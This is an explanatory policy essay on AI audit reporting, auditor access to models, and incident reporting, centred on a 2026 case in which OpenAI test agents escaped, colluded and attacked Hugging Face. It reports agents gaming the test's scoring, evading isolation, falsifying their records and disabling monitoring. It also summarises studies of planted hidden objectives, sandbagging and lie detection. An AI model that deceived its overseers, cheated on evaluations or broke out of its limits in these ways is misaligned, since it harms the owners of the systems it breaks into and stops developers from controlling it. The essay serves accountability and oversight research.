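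The recent cases suggest what a useful report has to contain. ARC Prize labels each score with its harness, reasoning setting and cost, and its testing code is public. METR defined cheating and gave the result under each way of treating it. A report should include the details needed to interpret a failure rate, such as the model's version and the number of attempts. It should also say how the testers handled refusals and how people scored on the same tasks. If the developer concludes that a model is below a danger level, it should say what score would have changed that conclusion and how hard its testers tried to reach it. Reports should also record corrections. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card shows that, nearly three weeks after publication, the company revised its results on a health benchmark because it had found a misconfiguration.

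Developers object that such detail could help people misuse the models, and they are right about some of it. A set of dangerous chemistry questions with model answers is close to a manual, and an account of the prompts and tools that produced the highest score would save an attacker much work. Publishing questions also spoils them for later tests.

Most of what readers need, such as the number of questions, the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals and the confidence interval, would not help anyone make a weapon. Developers can describe vulnerabilities after fixing them, as OpenAI did with CAISI's findings two months later. They could show dangerous details in confidence to a government institute or an auditor, as with trade secrets, but this works only if the institute or auditor is free to report unfavourable findings. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions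 about risk that depended on confidential information, although METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions.

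## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Outside evaluators usually want more access than developers offer, but until recently neither side had much evidence of how much difference the extra access makes to an audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for more access. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and so can easily miss rare failures. The auditor also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

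With white-box access, an auditor can compute how each part of an input affects the output and use this to search for attacks instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a few examples), which sometimes brings back a harmful ability that safety training had only suppressed. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documents and the company's own test results.

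The paper gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. By comparing answers to conservative and liberal users, the auditor can find cases of pandering but can't show that there are no others. If the auditor trained a classifier on the model's internal activations and the classifier couldn't tell the two kinds of user apart, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. It wouldn't be proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

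*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a more positive view of black-box access, which it describes as the necessary minimum. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and measure how the system actually behaves. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues don't settle this either, because they survey what each kind of access makes possible rather than comparing auditors who had different access to the same model.

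### Searching for behaviour that the makers have hidden

In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model that had a hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to API access did not.

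This result fits the argument for deep access, but one unsuccessful team is weak evidence, since it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The game also can't show whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference. An auditor can search training data for signs of an objective without looking inside the model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The models learned their behaviour from either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it, and were then trained not to confess by one of two methods. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made 10 guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess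 was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool. The tool had another AI model write many varied pieces of text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. This method is black-box, but an auditor would still need the developer's help to use it because most chat products don't allow it.

The white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. One tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, lowered the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%.

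Access to a model's internals may still be useful despite these results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced useful evidence that the agent overlooked, couldn't separate from noise or failed to turn into a hypothesis. A human specialist or a more capable agent might have done better. The scoring was also generous, since it didn't penalize the agent for nine wrong guesses. A real auditor who made nine false accusations for every true one would soon lose credibility.

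The best tool's success rate also varied widely between models. It succeeded in 87% and 83% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Since all four groups were the same size, its overall average implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Nobody knows which group a real hidden behaviour would resemble, so the tool's success rate on real ones is also unknown.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. All three white-box methods helped an auditing agent identify racial bias, but adding a method that alters activations lowered the recovery score for age bias by 0.21. Black-box auditing worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Such audits could become harder if newer models reveal less in their reasoning, as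 OpenAI found with Astra.

### Finding a model that hides its ability

A game about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, shows most clearly the value of letting auditors train a model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models. Some did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others did not sandbag, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models.

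The auditors couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Odd behavior made models that weren't sandbagging look suspicious in the transcripts, and it triggered false alarms in the tools that checked activations for deception. Training access helped, but the auditors still misclassified most of the models.

Even so, fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the score after training either way. This is a good argument for letting capability evaluators fine-tune models.

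Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that hides its ability for its own reasons. But the team that prepared the models trained them directly to hide their abilities, as a dishonest developer might, so accidental sandbagging could be easier to detect. The game had only one team of auditors and a few models, so it can't provide a detection rate that a regulator could rely on.

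### Whether more queries can replace access

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor who can't get one resource can make up for it with another. They varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much compute it had. In each of three tasks, the auditor was a small neural network called a probe, which the researchers trained on examples with known answers and tested on new ones. They measured compute by the number of parameters in the probe, which doesn't include the computation needed to run the audited model.

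The researchers then looked for combinations of resources that gave equally good results. If a probe with 1,000 queries and no internal access does as well as one with 100 queries and some access, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. More queries cannot make up for a lack of access if they never improve the probe's results.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups. A hiring tool that passes 50% of men and 40% of women has a gap of 10 percentage points. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the model's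 internals by only 1 to 3.

The value of queries is easy to explain, because a gap between average outputs is visible in the outputs. The main difficulty is sampling error. If an auditor tests *m* people from each group and the true pass rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the estimated gap is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*m* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*m*]

For the hiring tool, testing 50 people from each group gives a standard error of about 10 points, as large as the gap being measured. Testing 5,000 from each group reduces it to about 1 point. The bias audits that New York City requires of employers mostly measure gaps like this one, so their auditors would gain more from a large and realistic set of applicants than from access to the software's internal activations.

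Compute matters in this task partly because of the task's design. An auditor can subtract one average from another with a pocket calculator, but the probes had to learn to estimate the gap from examples, and some of the smallest had layers only one or two neurons wide.

### When the developer substitutes an answer

An estimate like this is useless if the developer gives the auditor false answers. Suppose an auditor asks how a lending model treats a particular applicant. The model rejects her, but the developer reports the model's approval of someone else. In their second task, Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect such substitutions in 1,500 small classifiers.

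The experiments measured success by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC for membership tests, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With access only to the model's yes-or-no decisions, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had, because an approval looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to.

Seeing the model's raw score, which reflects how confident it was, raised the average AUROC by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, probably because that layer retained details of the input that later layers lost. With all these gains, the average AUROC was still only about 0.69, but that average includes budgets in which the probe trained on a single query per model. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

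The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. The researchers chose substitute answers that the model had given with similar confidence to the true ones. For comparison, they also used the answer to the most similar input that had received the opposite decision. Such inputs were usually borderline cases, so the model's confidence alone was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly.

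Outside the experiment, an auditor has other ways to catch this kind of cheating. A black-box auditor could send the same questions through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those the developer supplied officially. Goyal and colleagues' probe judged each answer by itself, so the result of 0.50 doesn't rule out this method. An auditor could also run the model directly, on the developer's premises if necessary, so that nobody could swap the answers. The auditor would then only need to confirm that it was the model customers use. Internal activations supplied by the developer are less reliable because it could falsify them too. However, Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing one answer.

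### Lies told on instruction

The third task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city." Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. One Llama reply described Bishkek as a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions, and had to detect whether the reply was a lie.

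The table shows the average AUROC across the four models, using the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and a summary of token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe given access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts beat one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, but only by 0.02. The second probe also had token probabilities, which a developer can withhold. The margin is 0.06 over a probe given only the reply text, which is all a strict black-box auditor gets. The 3,000 transcripts covered only about 300 different statements, so more varied data might have closed some of the gap.

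Compute again made little difference. With 3,000 transcripts, using a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. Most of the benefit of access came from a single layer, so an auditor looking for this kind of lie would gain little from access to the others.

Mistral was an exception. Deeper layers kept improving the probe's results on it, and 3,000 transcripts with token probabilities (0.88) did better than 100 with one hidden layer (0.85). With a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, reply text alone gave an AUROC of 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. A rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore leave Mistral's auditor with too little access.

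### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Goyal and colleagues then tested the trained probes on other kinds of lies. In one test, a user announced a harmful plan and asked whether the model knew the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely said no. In another, the model deliberately chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a third, it misdescribed its character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lies the probes were trained on to 0.67 on the new ones.

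The probes did no better than guessing at detecting deliberate wrong choices by Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). This is discouraging for safety testing, because a model that sandbags on a chemistry test would do much the same thing. The probes' performance dropped least on Llama's lies about its own character, where the hidden instructions could again tell the model to lie. The probes may have learned partly to recognise the effect of being told to deceive, rather than dishonesty in general.

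More training data could lower a lie detector's scores on new kinds of lie. For detectors using all the hidden layers, the average AUROC on these lies fell from about 0.70 with 100 training transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000. More data helped in four of the eleven combinations of model and test and hurt in the other seven. More access also lowered the scores on deliberate wrong choices. An auditor who tested a lie detector only on the kind of lie used to train it would be much too confident in it.

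A real auditor would also have trouble getting the training examples for a probe. Goyal and colleagues took their replies from Liars' Bench, a dataset whose makers had already labelled the lies by checking what each model said under neutral conditions. An auditor could do the same for simple facts, but not for a question such as whether a model is concealing its reasons for recommending a supplier. The auditor could instead order the model to lie and train a probe on the results, but the probes that transferred poorly had been trained on lies of that kind.

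Access to a model's internals helped with substituted answers and familiar lies, but these experiments can't show how much it would help in an audit of a frontier developer. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each and learned from artificial data. Goyal and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, training data, company records or follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers. They say their results are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because another method might use those resources better.

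### Matching access to the question

An auditor can usually measure a model's average behaviour, such as an approval gap or how often it refuses harmless requests, by querying it. The auditor needs enough queries, realistic cases and confidence that the answers are genuine. Giving this auditor the model's weights would add a risk of theft for little benefit.

An auditor who suspects the developer of substituting answers needs an independent channel or control over the model while it runs, because the developer could also substitute any further answers sent through the same channel. An evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability has a strong case for permission to fine-tune it. For finding unknown hidden behaviour, the evidence supports starting with flexible prompting tools. Training data and activations are also worth having, but they haven't consistently helped. To check whether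 a safeguard ran last month, the auditor still needs the company's logs.

A law that set one level of access for every audit would therefore suit some audits poorly. Auditors limited to black-box access might be unable to detect a careful deception. Requiring white-box access for every audit would force developers to expose their most valuable asset even for a simple bias audit, and it still wouldn't give the logs to an auditor investigating a safeguard.

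A better law would state the questions an audit must answer and entitle the auditor to the evidence needed to answer them. The FRONTIER Act's standard of "reasonably necessary" access comes close, and Brundage and colleagues similarly want access to match an audit's scope and assurance level. Such a standard invites disputes, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for resolving developers' objections to particular access requests. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had.

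Goyal and colleagues hope that auditors and developers can negotiate, for example by substituting more queries for internal access. That could work for lie detection, where extra transcripts make up for part of the missing access. But a developer with something to hide would have reason to offer whichever resource was least likely to expose it, so the auditor or a regulator should decide whether a substitute is good enough.

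Developers can also give auditors deep access without letting them copy the model. Casper and colleagues describe systems in which auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers. In Goyal and colleagues' lie experiment, the probes used only 256 numbers for each hidden layer, averaged over the reply, and a developer could supply such an extract fairly easily. The developer would still need to check what the extracts revealed, since Casper and colleagues warn that some internal data could let someone reconstruct the weights.

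The access auditors need is also likely to change. White-box tools did poorly in AuditBench partly because the agent used them badly, and a more capable agent may get much better results from them. A statute that limited auditors to the methods that worked best in 2026 could soon prevent them from using better ones.

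## Incident reports and the outside investigation at OpenAI

Before outsiders can investigate a real AI failure, they have to learn that it happened, whereas researchers who run auditing games know that a model has a flaw because they planted it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, for about two and a half days. California had an incident-reporting law in force at the time, but commentators doubt that it required OpenAI to report the attack.

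### What the state laws make reportable

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and according to the Institute for Law & AI, they define the term identically. The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists four kinds of incident.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the attack on Hugging Face fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
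| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

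Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later reported that many of them aimed to fool the program that would score the test. OpenAI could argue that a scoring program isn't part of its "controls or monitoring". A regulator could reply that the agents also got round the barriers meant to isolate them, and that a test of hacking isn't designed to elicit deception of the developer. The Institute for Law & AI says it is "far from clear" whether the category applies. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules.

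California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In Illinois, the report goes to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred. Neither law was in force in July, because New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

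A report to California can be very short. The form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one if the attack qualified. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Illinois, like California, will give the public aggregated information without trade secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

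OpenAI announced its agents' role in the incident on 21 July. If SB 53 had applied and OpenAI had discovered it that day, the company could have waited until 5 August to file a confidential report. The public therefore learned more, and sooner, than the law would have guaranteed. A reporting duty matters more when a company would rather stay silent and no victim has noticed the incident.

Under all three laws, the deadline also starts only when the developer learns of an incident. A company that monitors its agents badly finds fewer incidents to report, so the reporting duty could discourage monitoring, much as a duty to publish test results can discourage testing. A separate duty to monitor would reduce that problem.

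### How the incidents of 2026 became public

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the July attack. It published its account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. In it, the company says that AI-assisted detection software first picked up the intrusion and that it reported the attack to law enforcement. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face shut the attack down itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

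*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) dates the attack to 11 July, which means the public heard of it after five days and learned whose models were responsible after ten. The victim knew that an autonomous AI system had broken in, and OpenAI had the records showing where the system came from. If both had reported to one authority, that authority might have matched their accounts sooner.

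The Next Web reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases within days of OpenAI's announcement. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that Anthropic's 30 July disclosure covered breaches of three organisations during tests dating back to April. The timing suggests that the publicity prompted other developers to search their records or to publish what they had already found.

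OpenAI's own review produced more disclosures. In late September, the company said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News. In early October, it reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Cohere, a Canadian developer, disclosed a problem with another company's model. It said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a contained test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

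None of these cases first became public through a statutory report. Developers disclosed most of them after their own reviews, and outsiders cannot tell what those reviews left out. Researchers and journalists mainly explained incidents that others had already revealed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House's framework for reviewing new models had no standard for public incident reporting, and that the industry had no formal process for it.

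In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for identifying cases in which agents act against the company's instructions or goals. It could capture incidents that cause no injuries, which the state laws mostly leave out. But OpenAI wrote the definitions and can change them, so fewer disclosed incidents could mean either safer agents or a narrower definition.

Governments could close the main gap by requiring developers to report every case in which a model enters someone else's computer system without permission, even if it does no damage. Aviation regulators likewise collect reports of near misses, because waiting for deaths would waste most of the available evidence. The Institute for Law & AI argues that observing real incidents can help settle political and factual disagreements about AI. A duty to report every unexpected action would go too far, because agents routinely overstate their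 success or stray slightly from instructions, and officials would receive more trivial reports than they could handle. Unauthorised entry into an outside system is rarer, and the owner of that system can often confirm it.

OpenAI itself now wants a stronger law. In August it argued that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court,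 but no court has ruled on his allegations.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It also says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. The other alleged targets include code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

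According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office has also called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", which may be a stronger claim. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Without OpenAI's definition of losing control, the figure could cover anything from a stray web request to a break-in. It also can't be converted into a failure rate without the number of test runs.

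Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about these cases. It says its subpoenas produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state has a count of incidents but very little evidence about what happened in each. Companies often negotiate over what a subpoena covers, so a limited early response doesn't by itself prove obstruction.

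OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand its agents' behaviour, had strengthened its safeguards and would continue to engage with Bonta's office. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems, or on instructions in prompts, to keep test models under control. This gives some support to the claim that the problem is widespread, but a common practice can still be careless.

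The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and neither claim requires the attack to have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count violations differently, but orders to change its practices are probably a greater threat to a company of OpenAI's size than the penalties.

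### Six days inside OpenAI

Pusateri also cited the independent report by Wijk and colleagues as an example of OpenAI's openness. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company's announcement, and published their findings on 26 August. Their investigation came before the embedded assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic.

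The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the bad behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh and set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded unapproved message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intrusions had gone, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry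 and planned fixes were sound.

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit. In their draft, the investigators raised questions about how the company had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August. After they noted in a second draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them for two more days on 15 August. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

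Because the second method selected a broader set of agents, Wijk and colleagues could report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly took part. If they had looked only at agents picked for signs of intrusion, they couldn't have told how many others saw the same messages and refused to join.

The extra time also let the investigators correct mistakes. They had assumed that a recurring word in the messages meant a phase of a project. On the third visit they discovered that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had helped organise much of the work. If they had published after two days, they would have misunderstood how the agents coordinated.

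OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, apart from the free model credits mentioned earlier. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. OpenAI also withheld some details about how it had trained and used the main model. At the top of the published report, the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

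METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators write that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern affected their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and readers can reasonably believe them while still suspecting that a team that didn't need to be invited back would have written a harsher report.

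### What the investigators established

In its announcement, OpenAI described an agent that escaped its test environment, used stolen credentials and exploited a previously unknown flaw. Wijk and colleagues found a much larger and more organised event. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

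The investigators also found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

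The numbers are better supported than the account of motives. The investigators checked whether their transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, although gaps in individual transcripts meant they had only a little over 90% of it. If they had traced all 100 messages, the rule of three would put the untraced share below 3%. Auditors could use this simple test whenever a company supplies two sets of records that should match.

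The account of motives relies on what the agents wrote while reasoning and on how other AI agents summarised it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the three investigators could check only some of it by hand. They found a number of errors and expect that others remain. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, which may have made them seem better intentioned or more impressive than they were.

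Using Sol also created an unusual conflict of interest, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed any. A model from another developer could have repeated part of the work as a check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records. The investigators could not have done the whole analysis by hand in six days.

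Some of the agents had falsified parts of their own records, and the investigators couldn't rule out cases they had missed.

The investigators also relied on OpenAI's word for several other facts. They couldn't search its systems directly, though they could request more data and they questioned nine of its researchers. They couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own staff. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. That report also drew partly on their work, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it may appear.

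The investigation's limited scope mattered most for questions about cause. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed each other's requests so readily. The investigators couldn't pursue this because the effects of training were out of scope.

For the same reason, their report can't settle the main dispute in California's lawsuit. Bonta says the attack was entirely foreseeable. The investigators found that by 26 June, more than two weeks before the attack, agents had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system and were leaving each other messages. This shows that warning signs existed in the company's records, but not that anyone at OpenAI had seen them. Security alerts, staff messages and the decisions to launch later tests would be better evidence of what OpenAI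 knew. Pusateri can fairly cite the report to show that OpenAI opened many of its records, but not that its safeguards were adequate before or after the attack.

### Investigation by invitation or by law

Critics of voluntary arrangements like this one often compare them with air-accident investigations. After a serious crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate and can subpoena records. It looks for the probable cause and recommends changes. The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer help with technical facts, but they do not choose the period examined or edit the findings. In its own case, OpenAI chose the period, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and could redact the report. The investigation could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

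Wijk and colleagues defend the access they received. They say OpenAI was very forthcoming, shared more data when asked and gave them access while its own inquiry was still under way. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. Their report also had the advantage of speed. It appeared about six weeks after the attack, while a full air-accident investigation often takes a year or more. The alternative in July 2026 was probably no outside investigation, since no public body had a comparable role for AI.

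If the complaint is right, the attorney general received a few dozen redacted messages despite having subpoena power, while the three invited researchers received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. A company has good reason to be more open with researchers who can't sue it and whose report it can redact. Legal power alone may therefore produce less information than critics of the voluntary approach expect, at least until a court enforces it.

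Aviation deals with this problem partly by separating safety investigations from lawsuits. The board's findings on the cause of a crash can't be used as evidence in a civil action for damages, so companies have less to fear from helping it. Legislators could create a similar body for AI, give it the right to choose its own questions and obtain records, and limit the use of its conclusions in court. Victims and prosecutors would still need their own access to the underlying facts, or developers could use a safety investigation to keep damaging evidence out of lawsuits.

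An AI investigator would also have to act faster than an aviation one, because wreckage usually stays where it fell, while a developer can delete logs, change a model or retire it within days. OpenAI said it copied the main message board on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and some of the agents' activity was missing by the time the investigators received the transcripts. Requiring developers to preserve models and records as soon as they suspect an incident would place little burden on them and would help any later investigation, whether the developer invites it or the law requires it.

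## The terms on which assessors work inside AI companies

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to negotiate access afterward, and needed three visits to OpenAI to get a reasonably complete set of records. Assessors already working inside the company could have started much sooner. Embedded assessment would put them there in advance, ideally with about the same access as employees who do similar work.

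### What assessors can learn from inside

Charnock and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper argues for the practice, give an example from METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March. METR found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) made Anthropic's software misclassify traffic from its internal AI agents, so that the company was much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside tester sending requests to the model would have had no reason to look for the flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

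Assessors on site can also follow up more easily. They can ask the engineer who wrote the monitoring code about an odd log entry, and they can compare the company's documents with what its staff do. Working on site can be safer for the developer than remote testing, because assessors can use company laptops in a supervised room and nobody has to send login details over the internet.

Developers worry about what assessors will learn beyond what they came to assess. Charnock and colleagues note that assessors may overhear conversations about unrelated work, and that employees may tell them things they haven't told their own managers. Such disclosures by employees are also one of the best reasons to have assessors there. Assessors' notes could also become evidence. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. A developer that invites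 assessors in may take on legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

The paper recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Assessors should get any information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. The developer should have only a narrow right to redact, and the assessors should say whether the redactions matter to their conclusions. Serious concerns that the developer leaves unresolved should go to its board or another oversight body.

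### The September pledges and the October negotiations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access". According to Reuters, Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

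Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It also says embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

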